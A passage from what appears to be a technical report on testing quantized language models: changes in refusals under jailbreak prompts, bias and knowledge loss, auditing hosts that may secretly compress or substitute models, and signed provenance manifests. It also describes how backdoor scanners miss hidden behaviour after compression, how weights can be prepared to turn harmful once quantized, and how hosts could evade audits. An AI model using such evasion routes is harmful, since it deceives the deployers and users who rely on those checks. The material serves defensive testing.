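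Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and set a margin of five points. The main compressed versions used the default 4-bit setting of mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers. One experiment was a stress test that makes refusing unusually difficult, and another used 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around refusals. Kaya also tested Q4_K_M files from llama.cpp for the two models that changed.

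| Model | Compressed version | Test | Change in replies that did what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Default 4-bit | Stress test | +6.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Default 4-bit | Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Default 4-bit | Both | −1.6 and +3.8 points, not significant |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Q4_K_M | Stress test | −1.2 points, not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Q4_K_M | Jailbreak prompts | +2.5 points, not significant |

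After compression, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text more often in the stress test, but not on the jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts and did not change in the stress test. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so the lower compliance does not make it safer in general. No 8-bit version changed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

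The results for Q4_K_M are encouraging but do not show that the compressed models behave the same as the originals. The 95% interval for Llama 3.2 3B ran from −0.8 to +6.0 points, so a change of more than five points remains possible. The judge's verdict also changed on 11.5% of prompts for one Q4_K_M file and 15.8% for the other, although the changes largely cancelled out. Kaya made these files without an importance matrix, and files made with one might behave differently.

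To find the cause of the changes, Kaya made versions of the model with random errors in the weights, the same size as the rounding errors. On average, the random errors had almost no effect on compliance. But when Kaya scaled the actual rounding errors up or down, the change in behaviour grew or shrank roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on exactly how the weights in a particular file were rounded, and can't be predicted from the number of bits. This may explain why studies of different 4-bit files reach different conclusions.

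The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 6.2-point rise for Qwen2.5-3B was measured with an automatic judge. With Kaya's labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya and the judge often disagreed about replies cut off by the length limit, and Kaya was the only human who labelled them.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models with up to about 7 billion weights, and found much larger changes. In ten combinations, the quality of ordinary text stayed close to the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ files, and the other three were two-bit or three-bit GGUF files.

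Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusals, which fell by 68 points after compression with GPTQ, while its quality score rose by 8.5 points. A deployer who checked only for a loss of quality would have approved the compressed model. An equivalence test on the quality score might have led them to reject it, because such a test also counts a large improvement as a change.

In the same study, refusal rates measured by an AI judge changed by less than three points for GGUF formats Q5_K_M and larger. Q4_K_M stayed within the same range, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after the full set of safety checks. The study did not run formal equivalence tests, so these small changes do not prove that the compressed models are equivalent to the originals.

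Test results also depend on how the tester recognises a refusal. On Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, an AI judge and a search for typical refusal phrases gave results that differed by 65 points. A second AI judge agreed with the main one on about 90% of the items it checked, and its labels did not change the status of any of the ten dangerous files. Two AI judges can still make the same mistakes, so a tester should also read some of the replies.

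Earlier work is just as mixed. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested four quantization techniques on LLaMA and Mistral models, partly with human evaluators, in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They found that no single technique was always best at 4 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews the literature and calls the results inconclusive for models compressed after training. It finds more consistent evidence of harm to safety from methods that train the model further as part of compression.

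*Q-resafe* (2025) describes a way to repair a model's safety behaviour after compression has damaged it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues for protecting that behaviour during compression, partly because repair needs extra, carefully selected data. A repaired model is a new version and needs the same tests as any other.

For now, 8-bit compression is the more cautious choice if the model fits in memory. At 4 bits, a deployer has to test the particular file. Churn in Kaya's stress test was about 18% for two of the default 4-bit versions, and at that rate the formula gives a rough estimate of 450 prompts for a five-point margin. A quick trial with 50 prompts would reveal a collapse like that of Llama 3.2 1B but could easily miss a six-point change.

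### Social bias

An average can also hide changes that affect some groups of people more than others. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of up to 14 billion weights with 50 compressed versions. The comparison used 13 sets of test questions on social bias and produced about 5 million responses.

After correction for the large number of comparisons, 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and those scores were about as likely to improve as to get worse. Several well-known tests, including one about predicting income and another about loan defaults, showed almost no significant change. Compression to 8 bits had much less effect than compression to 4 bits.

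Individual responses changed more often. In one set of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score had not changed significantly. Some of this switching may be ordinary instability, like the changes Kaya saw at 8 bits. The automatic classifier that Hua and colleagues used for open-ended replies was also imprecise on some tests.

The original model's uncertainty predicted well which responses would change. Compression typically changed 10% to 20% of the model's choices when the original was unsure between the possible answers, but less than 2% on most tests when it was confident. A deployer with little time could therefore start with the questions on which the original was least certain, much as Rane did with close decisions by image models.

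After compression, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, and the pattern differed between model families. Larger models were not consistently more stable. A deployer whose system makes decisions about people should therefore calculate results for each group separately. Each group needs enough test items of its own, since a sample that is large enough overall may contain only a few dozen items for a small group.

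### Knowledge of facts and words

Small models can lose a lot of knowledge when compressed to two bits and still write fluently. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 GGUF models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights. (This Singh is not the author of the audit.) They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each word in a sentence.

At Q2_K, every model with fewer than 2 billion weights gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than its least compressed version. Most could still put the words into sentences. At 16 bits, IBM's Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At Q2_K, its output stated that the word was not recognised English but still included a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. The short coding screen that Patodiya proposed for registries would not detect this kind of loss.

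Model size made a large difference. Among Qwen2.5 models at Q2_K, the 1.5B version lost 66.6% of its correct definitions, while the 7B version lost 3.6%. Most models with about 3 billion weights or more held up well. At Q4_K_M, the researchers found no significant loss in any model with at least a billion weights. Ollama's file and another publisher's file of the same model sometimes lost different amounts, so a test of one does not cover the other.

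The small models also lost more rare words than common ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted facts into three groups by popularity and measured how much of its original accuracy a compressed model kept in each. It reports that, by contrast, the models lost a larger share of their accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Those models had 8 to 9 billion weights, and popularity meant visits to Wikipedia pages, so the two findings do not directly conflict, but a deployer can't assume that familiar facts are safe.

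By contrast, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, described by Singh and colleagues, found that compression only modestly reduced factual recall in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The 4-bit versions were not consistently worse than the 8-bit ones. Models lost more on the kinds of facts they had recalled unreliably before compression.

Compression can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a 2025 finding that compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that the original models had supposedly unlearned. If a developer removed personal data or dangerous knowledge from a model, the deployer should repeat the developer's removal test on the compressed model.

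Automatic tests can also understate losses in languages other than English. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found an average drop of 1.7% on automatic tests in Japanese, but a 16.0% drop when people judged answers to realistic prompts. Deployers should therefore test the model in the languages their users speak and have speakers of those languages read some of the answers.

### What perplexity catches and misses

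Many people judge a compressed model by its perplexity because it takes little compute and needs no labeled answers. The test program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of a text, then averages the results. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average.

Perplexity catches general damage very well. One of Kaya's files, a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B, had a perplexity about 11,000 times that of the original, and Kaya excluded it as broken. Smaller increases are much harder to interpret. The table converts Kaya's measurements, made on the original models' replies to 200 harmless prompts, into perplexity:

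| Version | Increase in perplexity | Change in replies that did what was asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | 15% | +6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a 4-bit format called MXFP4 | 30% | −0.7 points, not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B with half the usual 4-bit rounding error | 0.5% | −5.8 points |

Perplexity increased twice as much in the MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B as in the default version, but refusals did not change significantly. The Llama version in the last row is experimental, and nobody distributes models in that format, but it shows that a change too small for most perplexity checks to detect can still affect refusals.

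Perplexity can stay nearly the same when a model's behaviour changes, largely because it averages over tokens. Suppose that compression makes 5 tokens in every 1,000 ten times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so the average loss per token rises by 5 × 2.303 / 1,000, or 0.0115, and perplexity rises by only 1.2%. The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses, so if those are the tokens that changed, the model can behave quite differently.

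Perplexity is no better at measuring how much knowledge a model retains. Singh and colleagues calculated it for nine models on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. At Q2_K, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two of the models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions while the second lost 43.6%. Larger increases in perplexity tended to go with more damage overall, but no threshold separated the good files from the bad ones.

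A deployer can use perplexity to reject files that are obviously broken, but a file that passes still needs tests of the abilities and safeguards that matter for its intended use.

### Testing the file that will run

A model can pass checks at full precision but misbehave once compressed, so deployers must run safety tests and security scanners on the file they will deploy.

Scanners that look for hidden malicious behaviour may also become less effective after compression. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried five detection methods on small image classifiers. The methods detected the behaviour in 20% of the tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, although the behaviour survived compression. The study covered one type of attack on two sets of images, so the rates may not apply to language models. Still, deployers should also scan the original weights if they have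 them, and not treat a clean scan of the compressed file as proof that it is safe.

### Checking a compiled model

Compilation can also change a model's answers, even without quantization, because reordering calculations changes the rounding and can tip a close decision.

Running both versions on sample inputs helps, but finding no disagreements may be weak evidence that they behave alike. If the versions disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 will contain no disagreements about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the versions disagree on no more than 1 in 1,000 inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 random inputs without a disagreement.

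*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides during testing how many inputs to try. It accepts the compiled model once the evidence shows that the disagreement rate is below the chosen limit, and rejects it once the rate is clearly above. If the test reaches a maximum number of inputs without doing either, the result is inconclusive. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable when a tester keeps checking them and stops at a convenient moment, so the method uses intervals that allow for repeated checks.

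The researchers applied it to models from 21 tasks, using two compilers, TorchInductor and NVIDIA's TensorRT. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the 840 checks produced 817 acceptances, 19 inconclusive results and 4 rejections. This suggests that the compilers usually preserved the models' decisions. But each check used small random variations of a single starting input, so the results are weak evidence about other inputs. To measure how often the versions disagree in real use, a deployer has to test them on inputs drawn from that use. A rejection also does not prove that the compiler has a bug, since ordinary rounding can change a close decision.

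## Checking a compressed model that is reached only through an API

Many deployers use a model without receiving its file. They send prompts through an API (a programming interface) to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers, and get text back. They may have little choice with the largest open models, because of the hardware needed to run them. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a guide from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI whose smallest setup for running its Kimi K2 model at 8 bits with long inputs uses 16 data-centre GPUs.

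The host may have compressed the model, and the customer can't hash the file, read the compression recipe or repeat the quantization. The customer can only compare the host's output with that of a reference, either a copy of the released weights run on rented hardware or the developer's own API.

| Check | What the customer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of answers | Many answers to the same prompts from the host and the reference | Can miss light compression, and reacts to harmless differences |
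| Scores on fixed tasks | Questions with known answers, and a reference score | An 8-bit version often scores about the same |
| Tool calls | Prompts that offer the model tools, and the developer's results on them | Tests the host's software as much as the weights |
| Token probabilities | A reference copy, and usually a host that returns probabilities | Some hosts return none |

### How model equality testing works

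Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different answers to one prompt prove nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore used a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The test has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
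2. Send each prompt to the reference and to the host about ten times, with identical settings.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character. Do this for every pair.
4. Average the counts for pairs of reference answers, pairs of host answers, and mixed pairs. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups and calculate the distance again, many times over.
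6. Find the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. If that share is below a limit set in advance, such as 1%, conclude that the distributions differ.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two host answers at 14, and a reference answer and a host answer at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the host ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The shuffles show how large a distance chance alone can produce.

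Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them to 4 or 8 bits. With ten samples per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. Many APIs return only text, so an outsider often has to compare characters instead of tokens, and the detection rate for quantization was lower when they did this.

### The 2024 audit

In summer 2024 the researchers tested nine companies that host Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model at one host, and flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the released weights. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Auditing one endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

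Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. When Perplexity's endpoint continued a passage about a book of film interviews, all three published samples gave the same publisher and year, while these details varied in the reference copy's samples. Less random sampling could produce that pattern without any compression.

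Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication. Services have changed since 2024, so the results are not a guide to choosing a host today.

### Light compression and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a host could evade such audits. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit versions, but these were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked about themselves, the models usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about size or precision less than 5% of the time.

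Benchmark scores were not much more informative. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, and on GPQA the 8-bit version scored higher. But Llama 3 8B lost about five points on a maths benchmark. To show equivalence through an API, a customer needs a margin and a sample size, just as for a downloaded file. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the full model.

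Model equality testing had trouble detecting partial substitution. On 70-billion-weight models, where the test worked best, Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from an 8-bit version. When these made up 20% of the sample, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is the test's false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version.

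That last result conflicts with the high detection rates that Gao and colleagues reported for models of similar size. Before testing a host, a customer can check whether the test works on a particular model by quantizing a copy and running the test on it. If the test doesn't detect the quantized copy, a pass for the host is very little evidence that the host is serving the uncompressed model.

### Using token probabilities

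Cai and colleagues considered comparing token probabilities the strongest check that needs only software. The customer runs the same text through the API and a reference copy of the model, then compares the probability of each token. The probabilities should nearly match, although they vary somewhat with the software and the type of GPU.

This depends on the host's cooperation. In March 2025, seven of the 11 companies that Cai and colleagues listed returned probabilities for one to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. The researchers saw more promise in hardware attestation, but hosts would have to adopt it.

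Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, developed a check that needs probabilities only from the reference. They sent each of 12 short prompts to a host 50 times, asked for one token each time, and counted how often each token came back. If the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a faithful host should return them about 30 and 20 times. A host that returned them 45 and 5 times would have a divergence of about 0.23 on their scale, where zero means no difference.

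In August 2026 they reported results for a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's own API, tested against itself, had a divergence close to zero. All six outside hosts differed significantly from it, with divergences from 0.12 to 0.57. The endpoint with the lowest divergence was labelled as 8-bit, so the label alone would have been a poor predictor of the size of the difference. The divergences also had little relation to the hosts' GPQA scores.

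### Checking for a different model

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. It compared each endpoint's one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" with the usual answers of 94 models. For 92 of the endpoints, the answers were closest to those of the model the endpoint was supposed to serve.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Likely explanation |
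|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | The host served Google's Gemma 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The claimed model with its reasoning mode off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved; this was Mistral's own API |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved; the closest match changed between runs |

The evidence in the Llama case was unusually good. Tokenizers split text differently, so the number of input tokens billed can show which tokenizer a host uses. For three test messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as hosts of Gemma 4, while other hosts of Llama 4 Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. Two of three replies also identified the model as Gemma. The host answered that it served Meta's official 8-bit release, but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

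Parikh's method tests whether a host is serving a different model from the one it claims, not whether it has altered that model. A lightly compressed model is still likely to resemble its original more than any other, so a rate of 92 in 96 does not mean that hosts have become more faithful since 2024. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 endpoints differed significantly, and 18 of those still matched the model their host claimed to serve.

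Substitution may be more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three of them and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test is evidence only about the samples tested and does not certify the service.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI tests the companies that host its models. It began with a tool-calling test for Kimi K2 and published the results. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the aim was to let customers choose hosts on performance as well as price and speed.

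The company released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Settings | Whether the host enforces limits on settings such as temperature, which controls randomness |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute first test |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares images correctly |
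| AIME 2025 | Long answers to competition maths problems, which can reveal damage from quantization that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | Whether the model calls tools when it should, and in a valid format |
| SWE-bench | Complete programming tasks; Moonshot has not released this part |

The tool-call check replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with those of Moonshot's API, according to the documentation for EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a separate version of the test. One score, F1, combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. The other score is the share of calls that fit the tool's declared format.

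In its announcement, Moonshot gives reference scores for its own API (91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro) and promises a public leaderboard of hosts. It says that differences between outside hosts and the official API were widespread, and that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd scores users had reported. Moonshot now enforces the right settings in its own API, gives hosts early access to new models, and works with the makers of the software that hosts use. A full run of the tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so most small customers will have to rely on published results. Because Moonshot sells access to its models and so competes with the hosts it tests, there is good reason to want others to repeat the tests.

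### A failed test with nothing wrong in the weights

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is the best-documented response to Moonshot's test. It describes how a contributor to vLLM, a serving program, ran the original 4,000-request test on Kimi K2. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no format errors, while the first run on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

Three faults in vLLM's text handling explained most of the gap. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. It also converted empty messages into a form that the chat template wrongly printed into the prompt. Its parser discarded usable tool calls because their identifiers were in a slightly different format.

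After Moonshot corrected the template, without changing the weights, the results table showed 1,007 valid calls. Another 318 calls failed the format check. In some of them, the model called tools that the request did not offer, which Moonshot's API prevents with extra software. The official baseline therefore measures the model together with Moonshot's software, and a host with an exact copy of the weights could still score below it.

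### Finding the cause of a difference

A failed comparison is a reason to investigate, not evidence that the host compressed the model. Many hosts add text to the customer's prompt, which can also make the comparison fail. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, and 15 of the 19 still matched the claimed model. Parikh also cites the AgentProv study, in which, when honest hosts had added a prompt, model equality testing wrongly rejected them 67% of the time.

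Reasoning settings also vary between hosts. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used the model's reasoning mode on nearly every call, three never used it, and one used it on 38% of calls. Serving software can affect outputs too. *DiFR* (2025), which compares outputs token by token, found that about 99.9% of one model's tokens matched when the checker used the same software and GPU type as the host, but only about 95% matched when the checker used different software.

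A customer can first rule out the simpler causes by setting the temperature and reasoning mode explicitly and repeating the test. The customer can then compare the billed input tokens with those of other hosts, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer supplies). At the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, sending a system prompt cut the surplus over other hosts from 19 tokens to 1, which suggests that it replaced a default prompt set by the host. For failed tool calls, the raw output shows whether the model or the parser made the mistake. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failures in the company's own serving software in much the same way, with a separate category for cases that need a closer look.

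If the difference remains, the customer can compare the host's model with local copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits. If it matches only the 8-bit copy, compression is the most likely explanation, though another fault could have a similar effect.

### What hosts disclose about precision

In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine hosts disclosed changes that could alter a model's output. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers for similar prompts. OpenRouter's listings can now show each host's declared precision, such as bf16 (16 bits), fp8 (8 bits), or fp4 and int4 (4 bits), but hosts can leave it unstated. Two of Parikh's four mismatched endpoints, including Mistral's own, had no declared precision.

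A host that lists a low precision has not necessarily compressed the model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, says the developer's own release is already in a 4-bit format, so a host that lists int4 may be serving exactly what Moonshot published. The customer has to compare the host's figure with the developer's. Some hosts' pages describe only the model. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, for example, calls the model natively 4-bit, which does not establish what precision NVIDIA's service uses.

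No one outside the host routinely checks the precision it declares. The endpoint that served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick had a declared precision of fp8. A customer who depends on a particular precision should ask the host to state in the contract what the precision is, whether every server uses it, and how much notice the host will give before changing it.

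## Recording and signing the compression step

Most people who use a compressed model, whether they download it or reach it through an API, will never repeat the compression, so they depend on other people's records of it. A publisher can already record and sign everything a rebuild needs, but few have a reason to. Liu and Tsai examined several specifications for signing and describing models and found that none requires the calibration data or enough detail for someone else to recreate the build environment.

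The available records establish different things:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on the checkpoint | Who released the weights, and that nobody has changed them since | Everything about a compressed copy |
| Publisher's signature on the compressed file | Who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether it came from the stated weights |
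| Bill of materials | What the publisher lists as the model's components and ancestors | Whether the list is true |
| Signed manifest of the compression's inputs | Which inputs the publisher claims to have used | Whether those inputs produce the file |
| Independent party's signed match | That the stated inputs produce the file, if that party is honest | Whether the inputs and the quantizer are sound |
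| Hardware attestation | Which program ran on which inputs, if the hardware is sound | Whether the program works correctly |

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of the model's files with a hash of each, a signature over the whole list, and an optional section for other details. To check a download, the user's software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models, where verification failed after the signer deleted the configuration file.

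Signers can use Sigstore, a public signing service, instead of managing their own cryptographic key. They log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account. To check the signature, the user has to enter the account they expect, so they need to know in advance which one belongs to the publisher. If they copy it from the download page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the account listed there.

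A developer's signature does not cover a compressed copy, because the compressed file is not on the developer's list. If a publisher signs a whole folder containing a 16-bit GGUF file, an importance matrix and a Q4_K_M file, the signature proves that all three came from the publisher, but not that the publisher used the first two to make the third.

NVIDIA adopted the format early. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Another NVIDIA document says only that the company has started signing models in the catalogue and aims to cover them all eventually. The two statements may refer to different sets of models, so it is safer to check each model for a signature than to assume it has one. *Model Signature Verification*, also from NVIDIA, distinguishes the signature check from the checksum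 test that NVIDIA's model-serving software runs automatically. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

A signature on a compressed model file is more useful when the company that trained the model also compressed it, because the user already trusts that company with the weights. The signature still wouldn't reveal a fault in the company's quantizer.

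### What registries record about compressed copies

Publishers on Hugging Face can declare which base model their model came from. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, note that public model platforms often lack effective ways to verify such claims. Their method tests whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another, not whether a compressed file is a faithful copy.

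The GGUF file may also contain some details about how it was compressed. In Liu and Tsai's census, 62 of 198 files had fields about an importance matrix. Another standard field, general.quantization_version, records only the revision of the quantization format, which many releases of llama.cpp can share. It is easy to mistake for the version of the quantizer.

### What the specifications require

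Four other kinds of record could fill this gap. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, and both cover AI models. SLSA is a framework whose provenance records describe how software was built. The most specific proposal is *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It proposes a chain of signed records from a model's training data to its answers.

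In the table, "room for it" means that a publisher can add the item, not that the specification requires it. An entry of "not checked" is not evidence either way.

| Specification | Source hash | Recipe | Calibration data | Tool version | Build environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Room to name the source model | Room for it | Not required | Room for it | Not required |
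| SPDX AI profile | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SLSA provenance | Room for it | Room for it | Room for it | Room for it | Room for it |
| IETF draft, March 2026 | Included | Label only | Not included | Included, with a hash of the program | Not included |

CycloneDX 1.7 became a formal standard in December 2025, as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). It can list a model's ancestors and describe how the model was made. One CycloneDX example, for a text-to-speech model, gives the base model's name and version and links to its records, but the base model's entry has no hash, so a checker could not confirm which weights it refers to. Even the model card is only recommended, according to the documentation for SBoM, a software library that supports the format. The tools listed in the document's metadata are those that created the bill of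 materials, though a checker could mistake them for the tools that created the model.

Sharif says that CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Liu and Tsai do not discuss SPDX, so their finding does not cover it. They do discuss SLSA, whose general-purpose fields could hold the matrix as a dependency and the compiler settings as build parameters. They argue that quantization needs a SLSA profile, an agreed set of rules that would name these items and require them.

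The IETF draft comes closest to what a checker needs because it has a record for quantization. The record includes hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the quantizer, along with the quantizer's name and release. But it identifies the recipe only by a label such as "gguf-q4_k_m", and it has no field for an importance matrix. The quantizer's hash identifies one exact program, but a checker can't use it to work out how to build an equivalent for another type of computer. The publisher could share the program, but anyone who ran it would reproduce the effects of any alterations it contained.

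The draft also records the rounding error in each layer and recommends rejecting files that exceed a set limit. This would catch crude damage, but Liu and Tsai point out that a small, targeted change can evade such a check. Weights prepared to become harmful when quantized can also evade it, because the quantizer works correctly and the rounding errors look ordinary.

The publisher supplies the error figures, so a checker has to recalculate them from the source weights rather than rely on them. The draft's sample record gives one layer a maximum error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These figures are incompatible, because the mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the maximum error, which is 0.00000144. They are only illustrations, but software that compared each figure separately with a limit could accept them.

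The draft's procedure for a full audit also has no step for the quantization record. It goes from the deployment record to the record of the original weights and then to the training data. The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. The March version expired on 2 October 2026. Liu and Tsai report that a second version, from August, also lacks the calibration data and a usable description of the build environment.

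Their finding therefore holds for the OpenSSF format and the March draft, and the CycloneDX example and schema are consistent with it. But it concerns what the specifications require, and they don't prevent a publisher from recording more.

### A sample manifest for one compressed file

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of the inputs used. The manifest below is for an invented model, with invented and shortened hashes.

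| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Compressed file | example-7b-chat-Q4_K_M.gguf, SHA-256 8d1f…c204 |
| Hash of each tensor | tensor-hashes.txt, SHA-256 40be…91a7 |
| Developer's checkpoint | ExampleLab/example-7b-chat, revision 5c2e9d1 |
| Checkpoint hashes | checkpoint-hashes.txt, SHA-256 b7a3…06fe |
| Converter | llama.cpp b9222 |
| 16-bit file | example-7b-chat-f16.gguf, SHA-256 e95c…3d18 |
| Recipe | Q4_K_M with changes; full list in tensor-formats.txt, SHA-256 17f0…aa52 |
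| Importance matrix | example-7b-chat.imatrix, SHA-256 c36b…f871 |
| Calibration text | calibration.txt, SHA-256 02d9…7be4 |
| Quantizer | llama.cpp b9222 |
| Compiler and processor type | GCC 14.2, x86-64 |
| Compiler settings | Fused arithmetic off; processor-specific compilation off |
| Tokenizer | SHA-256 6a4e…d093 |
| Chat template | SHA-256 f218…5c6b |
| Publisher and date | example-quants, 1 October 2026 |
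| Signature | example-7b-chat-Q4_K_M.manifest.sig |

The manifest lists the source weights twice because the developer signs the checkpoint, but the quantizer reads a 16-bit GGUF file made from it. With both sets of hashes, a checker can trace the compressed file back to the developer's signature by comparing the checkpoint with the developer's signed list, repeating the conversion, and then repeating the quantization.

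If the publisher didn't use an importance matrix, the entry should be "none" rather than blank, because a blank could also mean that the publisher used one but didn't record it.

The separate hashes for the tokenizer and chat template help when only the packaging has changed. If a publisher corrects a template, the whole file's hash changes but the tensor hashes don't, so a deployer can see that the weights are the same and concentrate on testing the new template.

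A publisher can sign a manifest that contains false information. Repeating the compression would expose most false entries that affect the weights, because the result would differ. The calibration text is an exception. Liu and Tsai could not recompute a published matrix exactly even from the right text, so a mismatch would not prove that the publisher had named the wrong text. The manifest establishes which matrix the publisher used, but not how the publisher made it or whether it is harmless.

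Publishers can put the manifest in the model's folder and sign the folder with the existing OpenSSF tool, without a new signing format. The tool treats the manifest like any other file. Records that other people add later should stay outside that signature, because changing a signed file makes verification fail. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a participant in the signing project's discussions, gives this reason for keeping build records and later test results as separate signed statements. Users could then set their software to reject a model that lacks a particular statement.

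### Publishing match results in an append-only log

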